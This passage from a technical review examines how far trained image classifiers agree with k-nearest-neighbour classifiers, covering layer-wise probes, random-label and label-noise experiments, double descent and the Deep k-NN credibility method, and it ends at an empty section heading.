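K(z) = (2^(L+1) − 1) · z^(2^L)

Suppose the nearest training input has a similarity of 0.9 to a new input, and another training input has a similarity of 0.8. The factor in front is the same for both, so the second input's weight relative to the first is (0.8/0.9)^(2^L).

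| Hidden layers | Weight of the further input relative to the nearest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.0005 |

With five hidden layers, a hundred inputs at 0.8 could still outweigh a single one at 0.9, by about 2.3 to 1. With six, the hundred together would have only about a twentieth of the single input's weight. These figures ignore similarities among the training inputs, which also fade with depth. The output shrinks too, to about 10⁻⁴⁷ with ten hidden layers. Its sign still gives the right class in exact arithmetic, but it would round to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic often used in training.

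#### ReLU and majority vote

ReLU, the most familiar activation function, returns max(x, 0). Its mean is about 0.40, so A is not 0 and the limit is a majority vote.

After rescaling, the ReLU kernel divided by L + 1 approaches 1/4 as depth L grows for any two different inputs, regardless of the distance between them. It equals 1 when an input is paired with itself. All training inputs therefore have the same influence on a new one. Suppose 60 of 100 training images are frogs, labelled +1, and 40 are trucks, labelled −1. The kernel machine's output approaches 0.19 for every new image, so it classifies them all as frogs. With 50 of each, the labels would cancel and the theorem would not determine the answer. Any two CIFAR-10 classes would produce this tie because the dataset has equally many images in each class.

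#### Between the two extremes

In the remaining case, each training input votes with weight 1/distance^α, up to a bounded factor. Suppose one input of class A is 0.2 from the test input and three of class B are 0.4 from it. If α is 1, the votes total 5 for A and 7.5 for B, so B wins. If α is 2, they total 25 and 18.75, so A wins. The rule resembles a majority vote when α is small and nearest neighbours when α is large.

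The activation determines α, which equals −2 log(A′²)/log(B′), where B′ is the mean of φ′(u)². For φ(x) = (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12, A′² is 1/2 and B′ is 2, so α is 2. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that if α equals the dimension of the data, the classifier reaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, a guarantee that neither 1-NN nor majority vote has. They also cite work suggesting that convergence is very slow, so the guarantee may require an impractical amount of data.

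#### Distances between inputs, not embeddings

The 1-NN theorem doesn't prove the 2018 claim, which is about distances between embeddings that the network has learned from labelled images. The theorem is about distances between the inputs themselves. For images, these are distances between pixels, which work badly for photographs. With a fixed kernel, the labels can't bring two frog photographs closer together, so the theorem leaves out the process that makes k-NN work well on embeddings.

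The majority-vote result doesn't refute it either. The Wide-ResNet uses a slightly modified ReLU, whose mean is also above zero, so if the theorem applied, adding layers should eventually make the network give every image the same label. But the Wide-ResNet has finite width and depth, convolutions and residual connections, and its embeddings change during training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether networks of finite width and depth can match the optimal classifiers in their theory.

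## At which layer of a network does the match appear?

A k-NN classifier can use the activations of any layer, not only the embedding. Comparing layers within one trained network keeps the design, training and final predictions the same, whereas comparing LeNet with the Wide-ResNet does not.

### A k-NN probe at every layer

To fit a k-NN probe at a given layer, a researcher stores and compares that layer's activations instead of the embeddings.

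Convolutional layers need an extra step because they output a stack of maps, which in the Wide-ResNet amounts to 163,840 numbers per image after the first group of blocks. Cohen and colleagues replaced each map with its average, leaving one number per channel, so that distances would depend less on where an object lies in the picture. The network does the same averaging just before the softmax head.

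Probes fitted throughout the Wide-ResNet became more accurate from layer to layer and came close to the softmax head's accuracy at a different depth for each dataset. In the block names below, the first number is the group and the second is the block within it, counting from zero.

| Dataset | Block where k-NN nears the head's accuracy | Position among the 12 residual blocks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | unit_2_2 | 7th |
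| CIFAR-10 | unit_3_2 | 11th |
| CIFAR-100 | unit_3_3 | 12th |

k-NN matches the network's accuracy at a later layer when the dataset is harder. On CIFAR-100 it needs the whole network, since the embedding comes from the last block. On MNIST the gap is small from the start, because k-NN already classifies about 97% of the digits correctly from raw pixels.

These results are accuracies, not agreement rates, so they show where a close match becomes possible, not where it begins.

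### A sudden change in ImageNet networks

Cohen and colleagues describe the improvement along the network as gradual. In the doctoral thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), Doimo found a much more abrupt change in networks trained on ImageNet. The relevant chapter expands on *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020).

Doimo took 300 training images from each of 300 ImageNet classes and found the 30 nearest neighbours of every image at each layer. The neighbourhood overlap between layers l and m is the average share of neighbours that an image has in common at both:

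χ(l, m) = (1/N) Σ_i |N_l(i) ∩ N_m(i)| / k

Here N = 90,000 is the number of images, and N_l(i) is the set of the k images nearest to image i at layer l. A second version, the label overlap, is the average fraction of an image's neighbours that belong to the same class as the image. Neighbours drawn at random would give a label overlap of about 0.003.

In ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers, most of the increase in label overlap comes near the end:

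| Layer | Label overlap |
|---|---|
| 142 | 0.10 |
| 145 | 0.2 |
| 148 | 0.5 |
| 151 | 0.72 |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 |

After the first layer and up to layer 142, the neighbours change slowly, with consecutive layers sharing about 95% of them. After layer 142, the figure drops to 55% in a single step. Doimo compares the change to nucleation, in which ordered crystals form in a disordered liquid.

Neighbours in the early layers carry little information about class. At layer 34, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. The images that appeared this often mostly showed simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on a plain background. A k-NN vote there would depend largely on the same few images, whatever the query.

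Broad categories separate before specific ones. By layer 97, the images form two main clusters, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts. Those two clusters still contain 97% of the images at layer 142. At layer 145 there are smaller clusters of spiders, dogs or cars, and by layer 148 some clusters contain a single class. A k-NN probe would therefore distinguish animals from artefacts at an earlier layer than it could identify a dog's breed.

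Doimo repeated the overlap measurements on ten convolutional networks. In all of them the overlap rose substantially only near the output, and the rise tended to be later and steeper in deeper networks.

A vision transformer with 24 blocks changed more gradually. The label overlap of its class token was about 0.4 midway through the network, levelled off near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ended at 0.75. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) also describes smoother changes across layers in attention-based models than in convolutional ones.

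The layer where the match peaks also depends on the training task. In Image GPT, a transformer trained without labels to generate images, label overlap peaked at 0.35 at layer 20 and fell to zero by the final layer. The last layers have to produce pixels, which doesn't require grouping images by class.

### Why linear probes rise more steadily

Doimo also trained linear probes on ResNet-152, and their accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost in a straight line with depth, peaking only at the end of the network. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports that linear-probe accuracy improves towards the top layer in every architecture tested. So the same network can seem to separate its classes gradually or suddenly, depending on how separation is measured.

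One reason is that a linear probe can learn to ignore directions that describe features such as lighting or background. k-NN includes every direction in its distances, so its accuracy improves only once differences between classes account for most of the distance between examples.

This flexibility can also make a linear probe uninformative. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a probe's accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity as well as the information in the layer. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, for example, logistic regression completely separated the CIFAR-10 training classes after the first convolution of VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network. That layer outputs 64 channels of 32 by 32, or 65,536 numbers per image without pooling. With more numbers per image than there are training images, flat boundaries can separate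 almost any labelling.

Linear-probe accuracy can jump or fall between layers rather than rise steadily. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table. Averaged over 49 datasets, linear-probe accuracy jumped from 0.467 to 0.780 between two consecutive blocks. In one example from *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, a probe for a single class reached 100% accuracy early in the network, fell to 50% for a few layers, and then spiked repeatedly.

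### Pooling and the choice of scale

The two measurements on ResNet-152 also differ because Doimo averaged each convolutional map for the linear probes but kept the full maps when finding neighbours. Averaging alone can change most of the neighbours. When ResNet-152 averages its last maps, an image keeps only 31% of its 30 nearest neighbours.

Jia and colleagues measured how much pooling affects k-NN accuracy. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and used its last convolutional block to classify the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011:

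| Pooling of the last block's maps | k-NN accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.96 |
| Average | 55.07 |
| Maximum (the largest value in each map) | 63.67 |

The average-pooling result is close to the 54.72% that Nguyen and colleagues got for k-NN on the same birds with a network trained on ImageNet. Maximum pooling may do better because a distinctive beak or wing bar takes up only a small part of a photograph, and averaging dilutes it.

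With maximum pooling throughout, k-NN accuracy rose with each block:

| Convolutional block | k-NN accuracy (%) | Gain over the previous block (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.23 | |
| 2 | 9.51 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 19.26 | 9.75 |
| 4 | 35.47 | 16.21 |
| 5 | 63.67 | 28.20 |

In percentage points, the gains grow with each block, and the last block adds almost half of the final accuracy. In relative terms, progress looks steady, with accuracy roughly doubling at each block after the second. This network's softmax head predicts ImageNet classes, not bird species, so the figures measure how useful the neighbours are at each block but not whether k-NN agrees with the head.

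How sudden a change appears also depends on the unit used to measure depth. The jump in ResNet-152 takes nine layers, about 6% of the network, but those layers make up its entire last group of residual blocks. In the much shorter Wide-ResNet, the last group holds a third of the blocks, and k-NN catches up within that group on both CIFAR datasets. The "gradual" and "sudden" results may therefore be much the same late change measured on different scales.

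k-NN accuracy can also rise at an earlier layer than label overlap, because a vote among 300 classes can succeed well before most of the neighbours have the right label. If an image has three neighbours from its own class and one from each of 27 other classes, its label overlap is only 0.10, but k-NN still classifies it correctly. At layer 142 of ResNet-152, however, most images have almost no neighbours of their own class and a minority have many, so the average overlap of 0.10 doesn't determine how accurate k-NN would be.

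### Some layers become more mixed during training

The results so far compare layers after training. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, followed individual layers while training was under way. Their measure imagines picking a neighbour at random for each image in a batch, with closer images more likely to be picked, and asks how likely the neighbour is to have the same label. For a batch of b images with activations x and labels y, the soft nearest neighbour loss is

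loss = −(1/b) Σ_i log [ Σ_{j≠i, y_j=y_i} exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) / Σ_{m≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_m‖²/T) ]

The temperature T sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance, and Frosst and colleagues use the T that minimises the loss.

Suppose T is 1 and an image has only two neighbours, one of its own class at a squared distance of 1 and one of another class at a squared distance of 2. Their weights are 0.37 and 0.14, so the chance of picking the image's own class is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two neighbours swap places, the chance falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. In a large batch with ten equally common classes mixed at random, the loss is about 2.3.

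Frosst and colleagues tracked this loss in each layer of the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At first it fell sharply in every layer. It then kept falling in the last layer but rose in the others, which means the classes became more mixed in those layers as training went on. They attribute this to the earlier layers learning features that several classes share. A layer that detects fur, for example, could place cats and dogs close together.

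This is compatible with k-NN accuracy rising from layer to layer in a trained network, because the last layer can be the best separated at the end of training even if the layers before it were better separated earlier in training. It also means that training doesn't improve k-NN in every layer at once. In the ResNet's first three blocks, the average loss stayed fairly constant or increased.

In a small network trained on MNIST, by contrast, the loss fell in every layer. Frosst and colleagues suggest this is because the digits are already easy to separate as pixels.

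### Prediction depth

The layer at which the match appears varies widely between images, which an average over all images does not show. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur measured this layer for each image in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They fitted k-NN probes with k = 30 on the input, after several layers, and after the softmax. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the probe and all later probes give the same class as the network.

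For example, suppose the network classifies an image as a frog, and the probes at layers 0 (the input) to 5 output truck, frog, cat, frog, frog and frog. The prediction depth is 3. The layer 1 probe also output frog, but it doesn't count because the layer 2 probe output cat. If every probe matches the network's classification, including the one on the input, the depth is 0.

The definition of prediction depth requires the final probe to agree with the network. After the softmax it almost always does, because training pushes the probability of the correct class close to 1, so the training images of each class gather near a single point in probability space. In a two-class experiment with ordinary training, the larger logit exceeded the other by 16 on average, and a gap of that size gives the other class a probability of about one in ten million. A new image that the network classifies as a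 frog will usually land near the training images of frogs, even if the classification is wrong. The final probe and the network always disagreed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 images, and those images received no prediction depth.

Baldock and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a VGG16 and a seven-layer perceptron on each of four datasets. For ResNet-18, the average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR datasets come in the same order as in the 2018 results.

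Within a dataset, images with a high prediction depth tended to be visually confusing or mislabelled. The networks learned them later in training and classified them less accurately, and separately trained networks agreed on them less often. Networks also tended to be more confident when k-NN settled on a label at an earlier layer. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the gap between the two largest logits.

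The same image can have different depths depending on whether it was in the training set. Some photographs of ostriches, for instance, had a low depth when the network had trained on them and a high one when it had not. For the 100 images that fitted this pattern most closely, the full ResNet-18 was right 25% of the time, compared with 98% for a k-NN probe at layer 4.

Much of this striking improvement comes from how the images were selected. The network usually predicts the given label of an image in its training set, so a low depth for that image means that early probes already give that label. Selecting images with low depth in training therefore favours the early probe. The result still shows that later layers can move a photograph away from neighbours with the right label and towards another class.

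The layer at which k-NN settles also depends on how the network is trained. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to separate horses from deer using full-batch gradient descent, a very small learning rate, and a loss that drops to zero as soon as an image is correctly classified. The training classes formed accurate clusters only in the very last layers, whereas they did so earlier with cross-entropy and ordinary stochastic training. The unusual training also lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but it shows that architecture and dataset alone do not determine where the match appears.

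### Class centres in intermediate layers

The nearest-class-centre rule measures agreement at each layer more directly. In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) computed the share of images for which the class with the nearest mean at a given layer differs from the network's prediction.

They measured the mismatch between the network and the nearest-class-centre rule in ResNets on five image datasets and in BERT, a language model, on four sentence-classification tasks. The mismatch was generally lower in deeper layers, on both training and test data. In some networks, the two agreed closely across the last several layers. Since neural collapse makes k-NN and the nearest-class-centre rule equivalent, k-NN probably agrees with the network in many of those layers too, though they did not test this.

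In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) made the same comparison in a perceptron, a VGG network and a ResNet-18. The mismatch reached zero in fairly shallow layers for simple datasets such as MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers for CIFAR-100, as the 2018 k-NN probes would suggest. They used only training images, so their results may overstate how early the rule would match the network on new images.

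They also measured two factors in the match separately. On most datasets, the spread within each class shrank mainly in the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept growing through the whole network. k-NN needs clusters that are small compared with the distance between them, so it can keep improving after the clusters stop shrinking.

This early tightening seems to conflict with the late jump that Doimo found, but Parker and colleagues mostly used datasets with only ten classes and trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, their hardest dataset, the spread within classes did not fall significantly during training.

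Early separation could make a network more accurate, or it could just be a by-product of learning. Two groups tested this by changing the training loss in opposite directions. Ben-Shaul and Dekel added a penalty that pulls activations in the intermediate layers towards their class means. Final test accuracy rose from 99.61% to 99.69% on MNIST and from 54.11% to 56.65% on STL-10, a set of ten-class photographs, but they tuned the penalty on the test set, which inflates the measured gains.

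Frosst and colleagues instead rewarded the network for mixing the classes in its hidden layers. Average test accuracy also rose, from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks and training methods, so their gains are not comparable in size. But a network can evidently classify well without separating the classes well in its earlier layers, as long as the last layers separate them.

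## Does the match survive random labels and overfitting?

A network can fit random training labels only by memorising them, because similarities between images don't help to predict them. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2018) tested whether such a network still matches k-NN. In the second version of their paper, from May 2018, they concluded that the match does not depend on generalisation, but in a later version, retitled *The Connection between DNNs and Classic Classifiers*, they concluded that it holds only if the network has not overfitted.

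### High agreement on random labels

For the second version, Cohen and colleagues gave random labels to all three datasets, trained a Wide-ResNet on each, and computed MC and ME. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, k-NN matched the network closely on both training and test images. On CIFAR-100, the match was close on the training images, but the test scores were only around 0.85.

Chance explains almost none of this agreement. A network trained on random CIFAR-100 labels gets about 1% of test images right, and a second classifier with independent answers would agree with it on about 1% of them. The chance-corrected score is therefore also about 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the network trained on true labels. Disagreements rise from 190 test images with true labels to about 1,500 with random ones. So the match weakened on CIFAR-100, and the claim that it doesn't depend on generalisation was stronger than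 its own data supported.

Still, 0.85 is high for a network that has learned nothing useful about the classes. Clustering can explain it if training groups images with the same random label, just as clustering explains shared mistakes on real labels.

### What happens when training accuracy reaches 100%

In the later version, Cohen and colleagues measured the match by KL divergence instead. They tracked it separately for training and test images in three experiments with the Wide-ResNet.

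With real labels and ordinary training, the training and test curves followed the same trend from start to finish.

With random labels, the two curves matched until the network first reached 100% training accuracy. After that, the training divergence fell towards zero, while the test divergence rose and then levelled off. The fall in training divergence supports the clustering account. A network that has fitted its labels confidently gives nearly all the probability to one class, so a divergence near zero means that nearly all 30 neighbours have that label.

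The third experiment forced the network to overfit real labels. Cohen and colleagues cut the training set to 500 images for MNIST, 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, balanced across classes, and switched off data augmentation and weight decay. The training and test curves again stayed together until the network had memorised the training set, except on CIFAR-100, where they separated slightly earlier, at 90% training accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the test divergence also rose a little after memorisation, though much of the separation came from the training curve.

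Cohen and colleagues interpret the separation as a sign of overfitting. But the third experiment changed three things at once, and removing weight decay alone can make the softmax more confident and so change the KL divergence.

### How both results can hold

Cohen and colleagues don't explain why their conclusion changed. Both sets of measurements may be right, because MC and ME compare only the chosen classes, while KL divergence compares whole distributions.

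Suppose a test image lands between two clusters, and 18 of its 30 neighbours have label A and 12 have label B. The network also picks A, and becomes more confident as training goes on:

| k-NN votes | Softmax probabilities | Same class? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 12 | 0.6, 0.4 | Yes | 0.00 |
| 18 to 12 | 0.9, 0.1 | Yes | 0.31 |
| 18 to 12 | 0.99, 0.01 | Yes | 1.18 |
| 18 to 12 | 0.999, 0.001 | Yes | 2.09 |

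The agreement rate stays at 1 throughout, while the divergence keeps rising. On training images, however, extra confidence brings the softmax closer to the neighbours' vote, because after memorisation nearly all the neighbours have the same label. The same growth in confidence could therefore lower the training curve and raise the test curve.

On this reading, the overfitted network still mostly picks the same classes as k-NN, but assigns them much higher confidence than the neighbours warrant. Computing the agreement rate and the KL divergence in the same runs would test this. If the agreement rate on test images also dropped when the network memorised its training data, overconfidence alone could not explain the mismatch.

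### SVM and logistic regression

According to the abstract of the later version, the network resembles an SVM and logistic regression on both training and test data, whether or not it generalises, but resembles k-NN only when it does not overfit. The measurements fit this contrast only partly. In the random-label runs, the curves for k-NN separated clearly, but those for the two linear methods also separated in some cases.

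Logistic regression is probably overconfident too, since it has the same form as the network's softmax head. For a test image between two clusters, it can assign nearly as high a probability to one class as the head does, whereas the k-NN vote is split.

Linear classifiers also detect memorisation poorly, because they can memorise so much themselves. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) describes networks with a second head, a single linear layer that learns random labels while the rest of the network learns only the true ones. This head reached high accuracy on the random labels, and its accuracy kept rising after the network had almost fitted the true ones. So the embeddings of a network that has learned the true classes still contain enough detail about individual images for a linear classifier to tell them apart.

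### Where the network fits random labels

Cohen and colleagues also fitted probes to successive layers of the Wide-ResNet after training it on random labels. On all three datasets, the probes could reproduce the random training labels only in the last layers, whereas with true labels they had improved gradually from layer to layer.

To try to remedy this, Cohen and colleagues repeated the forced overfitting with two extra cross-entropy losses, one after each of the first two groups of residual blocks, so that the earlier layers also had to separate the classes. Test accuracy improved. The gap between the training and test divergence narrowed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but stayed about the same on CIFAR-100, where the network still generalised poorly.

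Memorising random labels evidently also changes layers before the point where a probe can read those labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that inner layers have low rank (roughly, they use few independent directions) after training on true labels, and much higher rank after training on random ones.

### Label noise and the vote of the neighbours

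Few real datasets are labelled at random, but many contain some wrong labels. If a network classifies like k-NN, a wrong label should cause an error only where it outnumbers the correct label among the nearest neighbours. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) turned this prediction into a formula and tested it in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*. Giryes also co-wrote this study, so it is not fully independent of the other 2018 paper.

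Let γ be the share of training images that receive a new label, which may happen to be the old one. A neighbour then has label j with probability

q_j = (1 − γ) C(j) + γ Σ_k P(j|k) C(k)

where C(k) is the share of neighbours whose true class is k, and P(j|k) is the chance that an image of class k receives label j if it is one of those relabelled. The chance that k-NN is right is the chance that the correct label gets more votes than any other when each neighbour draws its label from these probabilities.

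Take 30 neighbours that are all really frogs, in a dataset with ten classes:

| Noise | Share relabelled | Expected votes for "frog" | Expected votes for each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten labels at random | 80% | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Always "truck" | 40% | 18 | 12 |
| Always "truck" | 50% | 15 | 15 |

The formula implies that k-NN should tolerate a lot of uniform label noise, but fail near 50% noise if the mislabelled examples of each class all get the same wrong label. Networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet behaved in much the same way. Their accuracy dropped noticeably only when uniform noise approached 90%, or when noise with a single wrong label per class approached 50%.

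Label noise lowers accuracy far more when it is concentrated than when it is spread out. Drory and colleagues divided each class into clusters of similar images and gave one whole cluster the same wrong label. A test image in that region then has only neighbours with the wrong label, so accuracy should fall to about 1 − γ, where γ is the fraction of wrong labels. With 20% noise on MNIST, networks stayed near 100% accuracy when the noise was spread out and fell to about 80% when it was concentrated.

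These results are consistent with k-NN, but another mechanism could also produce them. Cross-entropy is lowest when a network's outputs match how often each label occurs among images it can't distinguish. With 30% uniform noise and ten classes, the optimal output for an image of a frog is therefore 0.73 for "frog" and 0.03 for each other class, and the softmax outputs came close to such frequencies. A network could learn these frequencies for the class as a whole, without comparing an image with its neighbours.

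Drory and colleagues also compared the softmax with the neighbours' votes image by image, using a small convolutional network trained on clean CIFAR-10. The median chi-square distance between the two was 0.143, which they call very close. This distance adds up the squared differences between two distributions, each divided by the sum of the two values. In the common version that halves the total, 0.143 is the distance between a unanimous vote and a softmax that gives two classes 0.75 and 0.25. Without the halving, the softmax values would be about 0.87 and 0.13. Either way, the softmax and the vote differ visibly in confidence on the median image.

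Even that figure overstates the fit, because Drory and colleagues chose k separately for each image, between 10 and 300, to minimize the distance. With a single k for all images, each distance would have been the same or larger.

Early stopping also matters here. Drory and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out images was best, before the networks could memorise many wrong labels. *Distributional Generalization* reports results for networks trained without early stopping. When 30% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set are labelled "cat", a ResNet that fits every training label also classifies roughly 30% of the test dogs as cats. A vote among 30 neighbours drawn at random from those training dogs would go to "cat" less than 1% of the time, and would tie about another 1% of the time. The network's error rate looks much more like that of a single nearest neighbour.

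This doesn't rule out a match with k-NN on the network's own embeddings. The formula assumes that wrong labels stay scattered among right ones, and memorisation can change that. A network that has fitted the wrong labels may have moved dogs mislabelled as cats in among the cats, and some test dogs may land there too. Nearly all 30 neighbours of such a test dog would then be labelled "cat", and the head would also predict "cat".

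### Do two networks memorise in the same way?

For a fixed training set, distance and k, k-NN always gives the same answers (apart from random tie-breaking). Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, asked whether networks are equally consistent. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 (two VGG11s with different random starting weights, a VGG13 and a ResNet32), then trained the same four on random labels. All eight networks reached 100% training accuracy.

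To compare what the networks had learned, Gu and Tresp used an image generator trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures. For each class, they adjusted the generator's input until the first VGG11 responded to the resulting image as strongly as possible. They then gave this image to another network and measured the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs, averaging over many starting points.

The divergence was very low with true labels, even between different architectures, but high with random labels, even between the two copies of VGG11. Gu and Tresp summarise this as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize", and conclude that networks are fundamentally different from k-NN. Adding weight decay or data augmentation did not change how similar the memorising networks were.

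Separately trained networks still disagree on several percent of CIFAR-10 test images, so "one way" is an overstatement if it means identical predictions. The generated images are also extreme examples of a class, so networks should agree on them most easily.

The contrast with k-NN holds for fixed features, such as pixels. But each network has its own embedding, and k-NN gives different answers on different embeddings. Two memorising networks could each match k-NN on their own embeddings while disagreeing with each other, so the experiment is consistent with the high agreement that Cohen and colleagues found on random labels. It does count against the idea that a memorising network approximates a single neighbour rule determined by the data.

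### Is k-NN-like behaviour a sign of generalisation?

Cohen and colleagues conclude in the later version that k-NN-like behaviour on new data is "a good sign of generalization". But their random-label results show that a network at chance accuracy can also agree with k-NN at a high rate, so high agreement alone isn't enough to indicate generalization.

Newer studies of partly wrong labels help to explain when agreement goes up and when it goes down. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on such labels and then fitted probes to their hidden layers, using the same wrong labels. Their main probe finds, for each class, the flat subspace that captures most of the variation in that class's activations, and gives a new image the class whose subspace lies at the smallest angle to it. For a convolutional network on Fashion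 MNIST, the relative gains they report translate into these accuracies:

| Training labels changed | Network's test accuracy | Probe on the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| 36% | 61.4% | 81.9% |
| 54% | 43.3% | 80.0% |
| 72% | 25.6% | 73.9% |

In the last row, the probe and the network must disagree on at least 48% of the test images. k-NN with k = 5 and several other probes were about as accurate as the main probe, and none was consistently best, so k-NN probably often disagrees with this network too. The table uses the layer where the probe did best on the test set, which slightly favours the probe, and that layer may not be the embedding. But in a perceptron trained on MNIST with 72% of the labels changed, the probe exceeded 80% accuracy in the later layers, while the network reached only 32%.

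The good features do not all come from training. In the same perceptron with random, untrained weights, the probe did even better at that noise level. In most other cases, though, the probe did better on at least one layer of the trained network than on the corresponding layer of the untrained one. Ketha and Ramaswamy also used the best probe to relabel the training images and retrained the networks, which improved several of them considerably but made little difference to others.

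For each mislabelled training image, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, found the nearest correctly labelled images in the embedding space and checked whether a majority vote among them gave the image's original class. They repeated this for networks of increasing width. With noisy labels, the test error of such networks often rises to a peak at the width where they can just fit every training label, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

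In two-layer networks on MNIST, the share of mislabelled images whose nearest neighbours came from their true class rose with test accuracy past the peak in test error, reaching nearly 100%. In five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it also rose with test accuracy, but only to about 60%. In ResNet-18, it dropped to zero at the peak and stayed there, even though test error fell again in wider networks. The ResNets had placed every mislabelled image among images with its wrong label.

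Together, these results suggest that agreement with k-NN depends on how far a network has rearranged its embeddings around its training labels, whether or not those labels are correct. The smaller networks left many mislabelled images near others of their true class, so the head had to fit the wrong labels as exceptions, where k-NN would follow the majority of neighbours. ResNet-18 rearranged its embeddings so thoroughly that k-NN should make the same mistakes. When labels are noisy, close agreement can therefore mean that the network has fully memorised the wrong ones.

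The gap between training and test KL divergence may be a better warning sign, and computing it requires no test labels. But it doesn't measure how badly a network generalises. On CIFAR-100 with real labels, the Wide-ResNet's test error was 21.1 points above its training error, yet the two divergence curves moved together. Cohen and colleagues tested the warning sign on only one architecture and three datasets, so we don't yet know whether a larger gap predicts lower accuracy across many networks.

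## Does a prediction depend on the nearest training examples?

When a network labels a photograph "frog" and its 30 nearest training embeddings are all frogs, the neighbours' labels match the prediction. The agreement rate measures only how often they match. To test whether the prediction depends on those 30 photographs, a researcher has to remove some of them and then either run the same trained network again or train a new one without them.

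Deleting training images can change a k-NN classifier's prediction. Suppose 16 of an image's 30 nearest neighbours are cats and 14 are dogs. If two of the cats are deleted, the 31st and 32nd nearest images join the vote. If both are dogs, the prediction changes from cat to dog. A trained network computes its predictions from only the input and its weights, so deleting even all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would not change them unless the network were retrained.

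Training images affect a network's predictions only through training, so the direct way to test whether a prediction depends on the nearest examples is to retrain without them. This is one approach to data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. Retraining is slow, and its results are noisy because two runs on the same data often produce different predictions, so much of the evidence comes from faster substitutes.

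### Checking the neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used neighbours' labels to judge how well the training data support a prediction. Their method, Deep k-NN, searches for neighbours at every layer of a trained network. For an input x and a candidate class j, it adds up the neighbours that have some other label:

α(x, j) = Σ_l (number of neighbours of x at layer l whose label is not j)

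This total, α(x, j), is the nonconformity. Papernot and McDaniel computed it for 750 or 850 held-out images, using each image's true label, to learn what totals are normal. The support for class j is the share of held-out images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j). Deep k-NN predicts the class with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility.

With four layers and 75 neighbours per layer, an image has 300 neighbours in all. If 255 of them have the label "7", the nonconformity for "7" is 45. If 300 of 750 held-out images have a nonconformity of 45 or more, the credibility is 0.40. A picture of a letter belongs to none of the ten digit classes, so its best-supported digit might match only 120 neighbours. That digit's nonconformity is then 180, and if only 15 of the held-out images have a nonconformity that high, the credibility is 0.02.

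Deep k-NN was about as accurate as the network it examined, with 99.1% against 99.2% on MNIST, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. Their confidence differed more on unfamiliar inputs, such as images from classes missing from the training set or ones that Papernot and McDaniel had geometrically transformed. Deep k-NN's credibility was below 10% on these, while the softmax gave its chosen class a probability of 20% to 50%. *How to know when machine learning does not know* (Papernot and Frosst, 2019) describes the method as a way to recognise such inputs from anomalies in the network's internal activations.

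However, the two percentages are on different scales. Credibility ranks an image against ordinary images, so up to a tenth of ordinary images should also score below 10%. The softmax is nearly always above 80% on ordinary test images, so a value of 50% is already a warning. A fair comparison would measure how well each score separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones.

Deep k-NN also gave low credibility to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, such as those in DAmageNet. Networks are often more confident in their mistake on the altered image than in their correct answer on the original. Papernot and McDaniel attribute the low credibility to neighbours changing between layers. An altered picture of a panda may have pandas as neighbours in the early layers and school buses in the late ones. Because the neighbours near the output agree with the wrong prediction,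 a k-NN vote on the embeddings could make the same mistake as the softmax head.

The Deep k-NN check is not secure against an attacker who knows about it. In *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin (2019) found altered inputs that reduced Deep k-NN's own accuracy to zero.

Even when it works, Deep k-NN tests only whether the neighbours' labels match the predicted label, so high credibility doesn't show that the neighbours caused the prediction. Cases of low credibility do show that a network can classify an image with little support from the neighbours at its various layers.

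### Estimating the effect of one training example

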